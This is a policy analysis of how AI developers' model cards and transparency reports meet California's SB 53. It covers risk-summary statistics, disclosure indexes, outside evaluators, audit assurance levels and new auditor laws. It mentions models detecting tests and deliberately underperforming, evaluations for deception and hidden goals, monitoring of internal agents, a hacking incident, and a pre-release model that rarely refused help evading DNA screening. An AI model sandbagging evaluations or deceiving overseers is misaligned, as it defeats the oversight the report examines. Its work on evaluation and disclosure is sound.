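OpenAI's arrangement is harder to follow. Its framework treats the European Model Report as the transparency report and says OpenAI "also" publishes system cards, which could mean that the legal report is a separate document. But SB 53 requires publication, so if OpenAI does not make the Model Report public, the system card has to serve as the legal report. The GPT-6 Astra card also now covers more than one release. OpenAI added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and another on its dots agents a week later.

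Someone checking compliance therefore has to work out which sentences the developer is relying on. An index at the front of the card, listing each statutory item and its page, would solve this with almost no extra work. Developers could also use it to catch omissions before release.

### Where the required items appear in 2026

The table shows how documents from three developers cover the main items. For OpenAI, the basic facts come from the footnote in its August update on GPT-5.6, and the risk information comes from the September card for GPT-6 Astra. The last column describes SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5, dated 14 July. xAI now does business as SpaceXAI.

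| Item | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 update and GPT-6 Astra | SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Link to a support page | Directions to a support chat | Missing |
| Release date | Cover date, 1 September | Publication date, 3 September, described as release day | Missing; the card has only its own date |
| Languages | "Multilingual", with quality varying by language | Link to a page on ChatGPT's language setting | No list, though refusal tests used six languages |
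| Intended uses | General use, with a less restricted version for vetted users | Any use that OpenAI's policies allow | Coding, engineering, design and professional work |
| Restrictions | Link to the usage policy | Links to policies and terms | Link to the use policy, and a warning about high-stakes decisions |
| Risk assessments and results | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, alignment and cyber | Critical level reached for cyber | Scores for cyber, biology and chemistry |
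| Outside evaluators | METR, among others | Gray Swan, on hidden malicious instructions | None on catastrophic risk |
| Other steps | Filters for biology and cyber requests | Stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring | Refusal training and filters |

Google spreads the items over more documents, including the chain of four cards that leads to the restrictions on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its risk evaluations in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards, which suits SB 53 because the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. Spreading the basic facts across several cards is riskier. The compliance clause refers to "a larger document" in the singular, so a court might not accept a chain of cards.

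The clearest gaps are in the Grok 4.5 card, which gives no way to contact the company. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page invites people to "reach out" about safety problems, but SB 53 requires the report itself to include the contact mechanism.

The missing release date matters too, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the model's launch on 8 July, six days before the date on the card. Forkast, a weaker source, reported that SpaceXAI had released the model without a card. The 14 July document could be a revision of an earlier one, and SpaceXAI has posted another version that may include some of the missing information. The card also omits the model's training compute, so these omissions don't prove that the company broke the law.

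SpaceXAI's card is better than the others in one respect. It warns that Grok 4.5 is not intended to make high-stakes decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight and checks by an expert. A hospital considering a model for triage would need this kind of warning.

### Cards from before and after January 2026

Anthropic's cards allow the closest comparison. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when Newsom had signed SB 53 but it was not yet in effect, and the card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after it took effect. The introductions to both cards describe the usage policy in identical words, and neither lists supported languages, output types or a contact, so the law did not immediately change Anthropic's practice, if it changed it at all.

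By 24 July, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5, it had renamed the usage policy section "Usage Policy and support". The September card for Fable 5.1 has sentences on languages and text-only output, a link to the support page and a reference to California's act. These additions match the statutory list so closely that legal compliance is the most likely explanation.

California may not be the only cause. The same passage names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of the company's models in Europe, which suggests Anthropic's lawyers were dealing with European rules at the same time. If Nesov is right that Opus 4.6 was below the compute threshold, the February card may have been voluntary.

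The length of a system card is poor evidence of the law's effect. The Opus 4.5 card has about 150 pages and the Opus 4.6 card about 210, but the additions included tests of financial analysis and of conversations about eating disorders, which SB 53 does not require. Anthropic was also changing the contents of its cards before the law took effect. The Opus 4.5 card had a separate section on capabilities, which the previous five cards lacked because the company reported those results in blog posts.

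Google also changed its practice before January. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, contained much more than the company had published when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and took an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google may have been preparing for SB 53, responding to the criticism that spring, or meeting European requirements.

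Meta also appears to publish more than it did for Llama 4. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines a Safety & Preparedness Report for Meta's Muse Spark model, among other documents.

xAI took as much as six weeks after release to publish the model card for Grok 4, but at most six days for Grok 4.5. SB 53 is a plausible reason for the change, but so is the embarrassment over Grok 4, and xAI had published the Grok 4 card before the bill became law. Axios noted that Grok 4.5 was also xAI's first release since going public, and investors expect a listed company to keep its disclosures in order.

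The content of xAI's cards, however, shifted from risks towards capabilities. In April 2026 xAI organised its Grok 4.20 card around malicious use and loss of control, and tied its tests of dangerous capabilities to its framework. Three months later, it described the primary purpose of the Grok 4.5 card as detailing the model's capabilities, and that card has no section on loss of control. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* states the same primary purpose.

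SB 53 has probably made the basic facts in model cards more complete and late cards less common, but there is little sign that it has improved the risk sections of companies that already published them. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and other companies already followed.

### Whether a low minimum will shorten the cards

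The law could lead developers to publish shorter cards. Writing and checking 200 pages takes time, and a company that publishes much less can now truthfully say that it meets its legal obligations. The ban on misleading statements gives large developers another reason to cut, since they might have to defend every optional sentence about catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer could advise the company to publish only the four summaries.

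This has not happened so far. Anthropic's cards are still longer than 200 pages, and SpaceXAI's grew from 22 pages for Grok 4.5 to about 40 for Grok 4.6. Developers also publish partly because customers want evidence that a model is safe to use and researchers criticise thin cards. But a long card can still contain little about risk. Roughly half of the Grok 4.5 card is results for coding, office work, AI research and search.

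Supporters of the law can reply that a legal minimum is meant for the companies that publish the least. Even a one-page report would have been an improvement when xAI released Grok 4. SB 53 also binds new companies that never made a voluntary pledge and existing ones whose managers lose interest in transparency. This argument is good, but it applies only to models above the compute threshold.

The argument is also weaker for harms that SB 53 does not count as catastrophic. About 18 pages of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card cover subjects such as child safety, self-harm, political bias and election integrity. Mitchell and her colleagues proposed model cards largely to show whether a model treats different groups of people fairly, which is not on the statutory list either. A developer that needed to save money could drop all of these tests, and its card would still comply with the act.

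## How much the catastrophic-risk summaries tell a reader

SB 53 does not set a standard for how detailed a large frontier developer's risk summaries must be, so a developer can comply with a single sentence or with 40 pages of test results. Both documents may be accurate, but an outsider could check the conclusion only from the longer one, and only if it contains the facts needed to do so.

The enacted text requires developers to publish only a summary of their risk assessment results, as the law firm guide Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says. Some descriptions of the act overstate this duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, lists the results of risk assessments among the things developers must publish. The limited requirement was partly deliberate,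 since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the amendments to the bill.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intent" instead of demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. This criticism fits the frontier AI framework better than the transparency report, which must cover tests the developer has already run. But if a summary contains no figures, readers still have to trust the developer's conclusion.

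The summaries could become more specific without a change in the law, because they cover assessments made under the developer's own framework. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed these frameworks should be among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the act. If a framework named each test and its threshold, readers could at least tell which results a summary should mention.

### What a reader needs to know

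The specimen report from the invented company Bracken Labs states that its model "stayed below the thresholds for weapons". To check this, a reader would need about eight facts, most of which fit in a line or two. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out a standard for reporting such facts about tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) chose its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

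The reader first needs to know who might misuse the model and for what. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group of novices with about $15,000 trying to make a dangerous pathogen. A test of whether the model can help professional virologists is weak evidence about whether it can help those novices.

The reader also needs to know the threshold and whether the developer set it before seeing the results. In one of the standard's examples, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, since answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. Developers' frameworks often define their thresholds vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety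 Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them, which makes it almost impossible to check a claim that a model stayed below the threshold.

Readers need to know which version of the model the developer tested, because a developer may test an early version and then release a stronger one. They also need to know which safeguards were active during the test. If the model refuses to answer, the test measures its refusals rather than its knowledge, and the low score will be misleading once somebody finds a way around the refusals.

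Testers also have to draw out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They can give it tools, let it try many times, write better prompts or train it further on similar tasks. If a summary doesn't describe the elicitation, a reader can't tell whether a poor result means the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't do enough to draw it out.

Sample size determines how precise a score is. A model that answers 12 of 20 questions correctly scores 60%, but the rough 95% interval runs from 39% to 81%. If it answered 120 of 200 correctly, the interval would be 53% to 67%.

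Readers also need a human baseline to interpret a model's scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When they added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test, but it still makes Google's results look considerably more worrying.

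Finally, the developer should explain how it reached its decision from the results. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) argues that a score becomes consequential when a developer presents it in a system card as a claim about capability, safeguards or release. Under STREAM, developers should support that claim by stating what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements.

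### How "no significant uplift" can mislead

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into a group that can use the model and a group that has only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. They then compare how many people in each group succeed.

Suppose Bracken Labs runs a trial that asks 60 novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. Of the 30 novices with the model, 14 succeed (46.7%), compared with 9 of the 30 without it (30%), a difference of 16.7 percentage points.

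The standard error estimates how much that difference would vary by chance if Bracken Labs repeated the trial:

√(0.467 × 0.533 / 30 + 0.300 × 0.700 / 30) ≈ 0.124, or 12.4 points

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result:

16.7 ± 1.96 × 12.4 ≈ −8 to +41 points

Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, and Bracken Labs can truthfully report "no significant uplift". But the best single estimate is that the model makes success about one and a half times as likely, and the data are also compatible with a model that raises novices' success rate from 30% to 71%. Many readers would take the reported phrase to mean that the model doesn't help.

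The trial was too small to settle whether the model raises the success rate. If the model raises it from 30% to 46.7%, a trial of this size will produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. Bracken Labs would need about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. A company that wanted to report no significant effect could therefore improve its chances by running a small trial.

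The conclusion also depends on where the burden of proof lies, because a trial can show no significant uplift without ruling out a large one. If Bracken Labs had decided beforehand to add safeguards unless the trial ruled out an increase of 15 points, the same data would have required them. Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Opus 4, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that multiple companies did so in 2025 over help with biological weapons.

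Bracken Labs could give a reader all eight facts in a short paragraph:

> We tested the release version of Bracken 1 with its filters off and after extra training to stop it refusing. Novices planned a harmless procedure that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. They had two days, and those using the model also had an hour of training in how to prompt it. Of the 30 novices with the model, 14 succeeded, compared with 9 of the 30 with a search engine alone, a difference of 16.7 percentage points (95% interval −8 to +41). Before the trial, we set our threshold at a statistically significant difference. The result was below it, but a trial this small can easily miss a large effect, so we added a biology filter before release.

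A critic could use this paragraph to argue that the threshold was badly chosen. The phrase "no significant uplift" would not have given the critic enough information to do so. The paragraph also contains nothing that would help someone make a weapon.

### How different companies report the same risk

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the three reviewers scored the report independently. All three reviewers then settled disagreements and sent their judgments to the companies for comment. They were judging the reports by a standard they had helped write, and the companies had published the reports before that standard existed.

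No report came close to meeting every criterion. On its best-documented test, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test but only 8 of 22 on another, so the level of detail varied within a single document. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one company provided some of the information, so a developer could improve a lot by including what its competitors already disclose. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a description of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

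All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

The format of the test also changed the result. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but a reader would have needed to know that the easier format might not show a difference between the two models.

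No study yet appears to have scored the transparency reports published under SB 53 in this way. The three reports that Reed and colleagues chose were among the most detailed of their time, so they probably make the industry's 2025 practice look better than it was.

Cards from 2026 also present the same risk in different terms. In their headline findings on cyber risk, Anthropic compared Claude Fable 5.1 only with its own models, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, a level it defines itself, and SpaceXAI gave test scores for Grok 4.5. A reader could not tell from these findings which model was the most dangerous, or whether Anthropic's model would have reached OpenAI's Critical level. The detailed results can be compared directly only where the companies ran the same test in the same way.

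### What the disclosure indexes measure

Several groups score companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using reports from seven of the companies and public information about the other six. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped publishing facts they once disclosed, and Meta's score dropped by 29 points.

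The index found that companies usually disclosed that they had tested for risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to understand or repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Overlap matters because a model can score well by remembering answers. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. But in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, it would make the model look safer than it is.

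Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring in *AI Transparency Atlas*. Their software searched for public documents about 50 models, and three language models voted on whether the documents covered each topic in detail, mentioned it or left it out. The exercise cost less than $3. Information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is worth 5 of 100 points, and information on cyber risk is worth another 5, so a developer could omit both and still score 90%.

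In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, expert reviewers grade companies' practices. The risk assessment grade covers six indicators, including tests of dangerous capabilities, disclosure of elicitation methods and uplift trials. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The other four companies failed. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute had to assume companies' official reports were truthful.

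The results for xAI and Anthropic show how much depends on what an index counts:

| Index | What it scores | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure about data, computing, models and their use | 14 out of 100 | In a group averaging 36 |
| Transparency Atlas, 2025 | Coverage of topics in public documents | About 80% | About 80% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Experts' view of risk assessment | D− | C+ |

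xAI's scores probably differ so much partly because its model card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, attacks and dual-use risks, which the Atlas weights heavily, while the Transparency Index also has many indicators for training data, computing and effects after release. The Future of Life Institute's index found large gaps in the tests themselves, including a lack of data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research. None of these scores measures whether a company's conclusion about a particular model is correct.

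### Complete reports of weak tests

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their reporting standard even if its tests or risk assessments are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outsiders the information they need to discover the flaws. They warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

A report can score well for completeness even if the tests it describes are weak. A developer that asked a model ten easy biology questions with all its safeguards active, and described everything precisely, could get full marks. A developer that ran a year-long uplift trial but described it in two sentences would score lower, despite having much better evidence. If customers or officials began rewarding high disclosure scores, companies would have a reason to choose tests that are easy to document over tests that are hard to pass.

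Complete reporting also cannot solve the problem of models detecting that they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues found had become more common. A report can describe the questions, grading and number of attempts accurately even if the model deliberately performed below its ability. None of STREAM's 28 criteria specifically covers whether the model recognised the test. An updated version should include a criterion on what the developer did to find out.

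A developer can also easily mention a risk without providing any evidence. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found safety fields for 75.2% of the models, but the safety sections frequently relied on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the developer had tested the model or where it had failed. Few of these models are probably large enough for SB 53 to cover, but a short summary required by law could have the same fault.

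Completeness matters because readers cannot judge rigour without it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of them tests of general ability. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. When more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Readers can't explain such differences without knowing how each organisation ran the test.

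### The case for short summaries

Detailed reports could help people misuse a model. Publishing the prompts that got past the model's refusals, or naming the steps in making a weapon that it helped with most, would save an attacker a lot of work. Even a result published without details can alert attackers that the model could be useful to them. Publishing test questions also lets later models learn the answers in training, which spoils the test.

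Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the summaries short. Describing how they elicited a model's capabilities may show competitors how to get better performance from a model in ordinary work. Safety staff often work to a tight release schedule, and writing a long report leaves them less time for testing. The ban on misleading statements also gives companies a reason to use vague phrases such as "no significant uplift", which are harder to prove false than specific claims.

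A legislator or hospital manager is unlikely to read a card of more than 200 pages, and its length can make important results hard to find even when the developer has hidden nothing.

Detailed reports let outsiders find mistakes, as SecureBio's second test of o3 shows, and help developers learn from each other while the science of testing is still new. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients were exposed to a risk of heart disease. Medicine now has reporting guidelines for clinical trials, and the researchers want similar ones for AI. They argue that good evidence protects against both too much caution and too little.

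The arguments for secrecy justify withholding a small part of the material, namely prompts, exact procedures, the names of pathogens and most test questions. They do not justify leaving out the number of participants, the confidence interval, the human baseline or whether the filters were on, because those facts are almost useless to an attacker or a competitor. McCaslin and colleagues removed or adapted criteria that experts flagged as sensitive. When they wrote sample answers, they found that many criteria need only a few sentences.

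A developer can often describe sensitive material without revealing it. In one of the standard's sample entries, the developer blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but leaves enough of the question to show what kind of task it was. The developer also notes that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. SB 53 permits redactions, so a developer could publish more than one vague sentence without disclosing everything.

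### Templates, layered reports and a full version for government

A template would make summaries easier to compare. STREAM includes a three-page one and says the same approach could extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Mamirov and colleagues recommend publishing the main facts as structured data, which would let researchers compare many models automatically. This format would also suit Illinois's machine-readable reports.

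A template written for one kind of test may not suit another. STREAM's current version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote it, do not consider it sufficient for uplift trials or for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to AI testing, excludes agentic tests, in which a model acts by itself over many steps, for a similar reason. Their results also depend on how reliably the model works, on the software that connects it to its tools and on the practice environment. A form designed for multiple-choice questions would not record these factors. Companies might also fill in a form mechanically. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking concrete questions, such as what experience the people who wrote a test had, instead of asking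 generally how the developer made it.

Layered reports address the problem of length. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends describing each test separately and making the main findings understandable to non-specialists, without leaving out the technical detail. A transparency report could open with a paragraph on each risk, like the one for Bracken Labs, followed by a page on each test and then a technical appendix. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, similarly want companies to consider who will read a disclosure and what decisions it might inform. A legislator may need only the conclusion and the developer's confidence in it, while a biologist would want to know how the developer graded the answers.

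Most people will read only the first page, where a developer has the strongest reason to sound reassuring. If the developer writes "no significant uplift" there and puts the interval of −8 to +41 points in the appendix, the report is complete but leaves most readers with the wrong impression. Every conclusion on the first page should therefore include its main figure and its uncertainty.

Some material is too sensitive to publish, so a developer could write the complete assessment first, send it to the state, and then remove the sensitive parts to make the public report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes something similar for models that companies use internally, with public reports that draw on the confidential summaries California already receives. This should take little extra work for a developer that already writes model cards and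 writes up evaluation results.

This arrangement would depend on officials who can understand the full version and have time to read it. Without them, the public would get less detail and nobody would properly check the rest. The arrangement could also tempt companies to label embarrassing results as sensitive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, says that redactions should not conceal findings "merely because they are unfavorable to developers". The state could enforce that rule only by comparing the full version with the public one.

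STREAM offers a less demanding alternative. A developer that withholds a detail can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement about it in the report. For example, Bracken Labs might withhold the procedure that its novices had to plan and publish an institute's confirmation that the procedure was a reasonable stand-in for a step in making a weapon. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but they would no longer have to rely only on the developer.

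## What the reports say about outside evaluators

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in its catastrophic-risk assessments, but does not require it to use any. The law does not define a third-party evaluator, so a consultant who spent an afternoon with the model and a government institute that tested it for a month would both count.

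Developers' own policies leave them almost as much freedom. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible". It would be hard to show that a company had broken either promise.

### Four kinds of outside work

An outside evaluator can run tests, attack safeguards, review the developer's reasoning or audit its compliance with rules. In each case, a reader needs to know who chose and paid the evaluator, which version of the model it had, how long it had the model, what access it was given, and whether it could publish freely. How much each fact matters depends on the kind of work.

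When an evaluator tests what a model can do, the model version and the level of access matter most, as they do in a developer's own tests. Who chose the tests also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the ones a company has selected.

An evaluator tests safeguards by trying to make the model do something its developer has blocked. A failed attempt is weak evidence that the safeguards work if the evaluator had only a few hours or was less skilled than the people likely to attack the model after release.

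An evaluator who reviews the developer's reasoning reads the risk assessment and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The evaluator needs the unredacted assessment and staff who will answer questions. The evaluator must also be free to publish, because disagreement that stays private doesn't help the public. Anthropic proposed such reviews in June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would publish its view of the assessment's rigour, any redactions, and the main claims it disputed.

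A compliance auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. Illinois will require such audits from 2028. The auditor will have to describe its methods, any conflicts of interest and any material deviations from the law. The developer will have to publish a high-level summary. Readers of that summary should check which rules the auditor applied, since a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

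The specimen report from the invented company Bracken Labs disclosed only that an outside company "spent five days trying to get past the filter". A fuller entry would still be short:

Bracken Labs chose Alder Security from two bidders and paid it a fixed fee of $60,000. From 14 to 18 December, two Alder employees attacked the release version of Bracken 1 through the customer interface, without knowing how the filter worked. None of their 100 separate attempts succeeded. Alder may publish its findings once Bracken Labs has removed details that would help an attacker.

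A reader could use this entry to calculate how high the true success rate might be. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 100 is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. At that rate, attackers who made 10,000 similar attempts after release might succeed about 300 times.

### Evaluators of the 2026 models

Developers differed in how much outside evaluation they reported in 2026. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 named no outside evaluator for catastrophic risk, while Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 named METR and others. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra included sections on work by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals.

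The sections on outside evaluations are short. OpenAI's own tests of monitorability (how easily people can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning) fill about 27 pages, while UK AISI's evaluation of the same subject fills about one. Apollo's alignment evaluation takes up less than a page. Sections this short can still report important results, but they have little room to describe the evaluator's methods and terms of access.

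Evaluators' own accounts can fill this gap. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates its work on biological risks. The group received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and got updated versions of the model on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI provided versions with the normal safeguards, with the biological filters off, and with neither the filters nor trained refusals for biology. It also suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

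Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help evade that screening. SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the biological filters off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with normal safeguards had refused throughout because the filters blocked the requests. The model's own refusals are still a necessary second barrier, because attackers sometimes get past filters and developers switch them off for some trusted users.

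A developer could accurately summarise this work by saying only that an outside evaluator found that the model refused every request. Readers would not learn that the evaluator had discovered a weakness less than three weeks before release and had at most a week to test the fix.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on release day, 17 November, and SecureBio's account followed 15 days later. The card also covers a test by another outside group, Sequitur Research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of the test, in which the model worked in a simulated laboratory and had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, so a reader would want to know whether the result could have changed the company's risk rating.

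The UK AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after the newer model was released and almost three months after the older one. The institute tested whether the models could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. It warned that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. In its blog post on the test, it also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access, a detail that a developer might easily leave out when summarising someone else's test.

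The table sets these two assessments beside two that METR carried out inside companies in 2026, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes them.

| Assessment | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, biological risks of GPT-6.2 Astra | Versions with and without safeguards | 18 days from first access to final report |
| UK AISI, cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Versions without cyber safeguards | Published after both releases |
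| METR, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents | Part of the monitoring systems | One person for three weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's hacking incident | On site, but evaluators could not query the model involved | Six days |

Payment to evaluators is often harder to establish than the dates of their work or the access they had. Developers usually give evaluators non-public access under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that the public rarely sees the terms. They add that developers can substantially influence when these assessments take place, what they cover and what the evaluators publish.

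### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in the leading companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors examine this material under strict security and publish their conclusions. To show how much confidence an audit deserves, they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

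- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information. They depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 has auditors take still less on trust, and is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

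"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It defines frontier AI as AI that is at most a year behind the state of the art, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The audits it proposes would therefore cover efficient models whose training compute falls below SB 53's threshold.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra probably corresponds to AAL-1, since SecureBio examined one model in versions that OpenAI supplied. If developers stated the level in their transparency reports, readers would know roughly how much the evaluator had taken on trust. The level does not measure how safe the model is, because an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards were poor.

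Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. A week after SecureBio delivered a preliminary finding about refusals, the finding no longer described the latest version of the model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface before release. They can learn what the model does, but not whether the company's monitoring works or its staff follow its procedures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have to internal systems, colleagues and documents, usually in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

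The paper recommends that evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and disclose whether a removal affected the conclusions. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body.

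The two METR assessments show both the promise and the current limits of this approach to outside evaluation. At Anthropic, one evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks. At OpenAI, the evaluators had so much material to review in six days that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and California's bill AB 1 would require companies to host them. These voluntary commitments would become binding if the companies wrote them into their frontier AI frameworks. A quarterly report would rarely coincide with a model release, so a transparency report could cite the latest quarterly report and list what had changed since.

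### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which directs California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the agency recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an organisation has qualified staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses.

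Under SB 813, a verification organisation may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the results. This stops a company from paying more for a favourable assessment. Read literally, the rule also stops a verification organisation from accepting a bounty for each flaw it finds, which is a common way to pay people who test software security.

No company has to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A company may still want an audit for legal protection. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system was audited to a recognised standard, although the audit does not decide the case.

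The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029 only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not take on a client if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An earlier version also barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. According to its official digest, the final version applies the ban only while the auditor is working on the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the client a few days later. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for moves in both directions.

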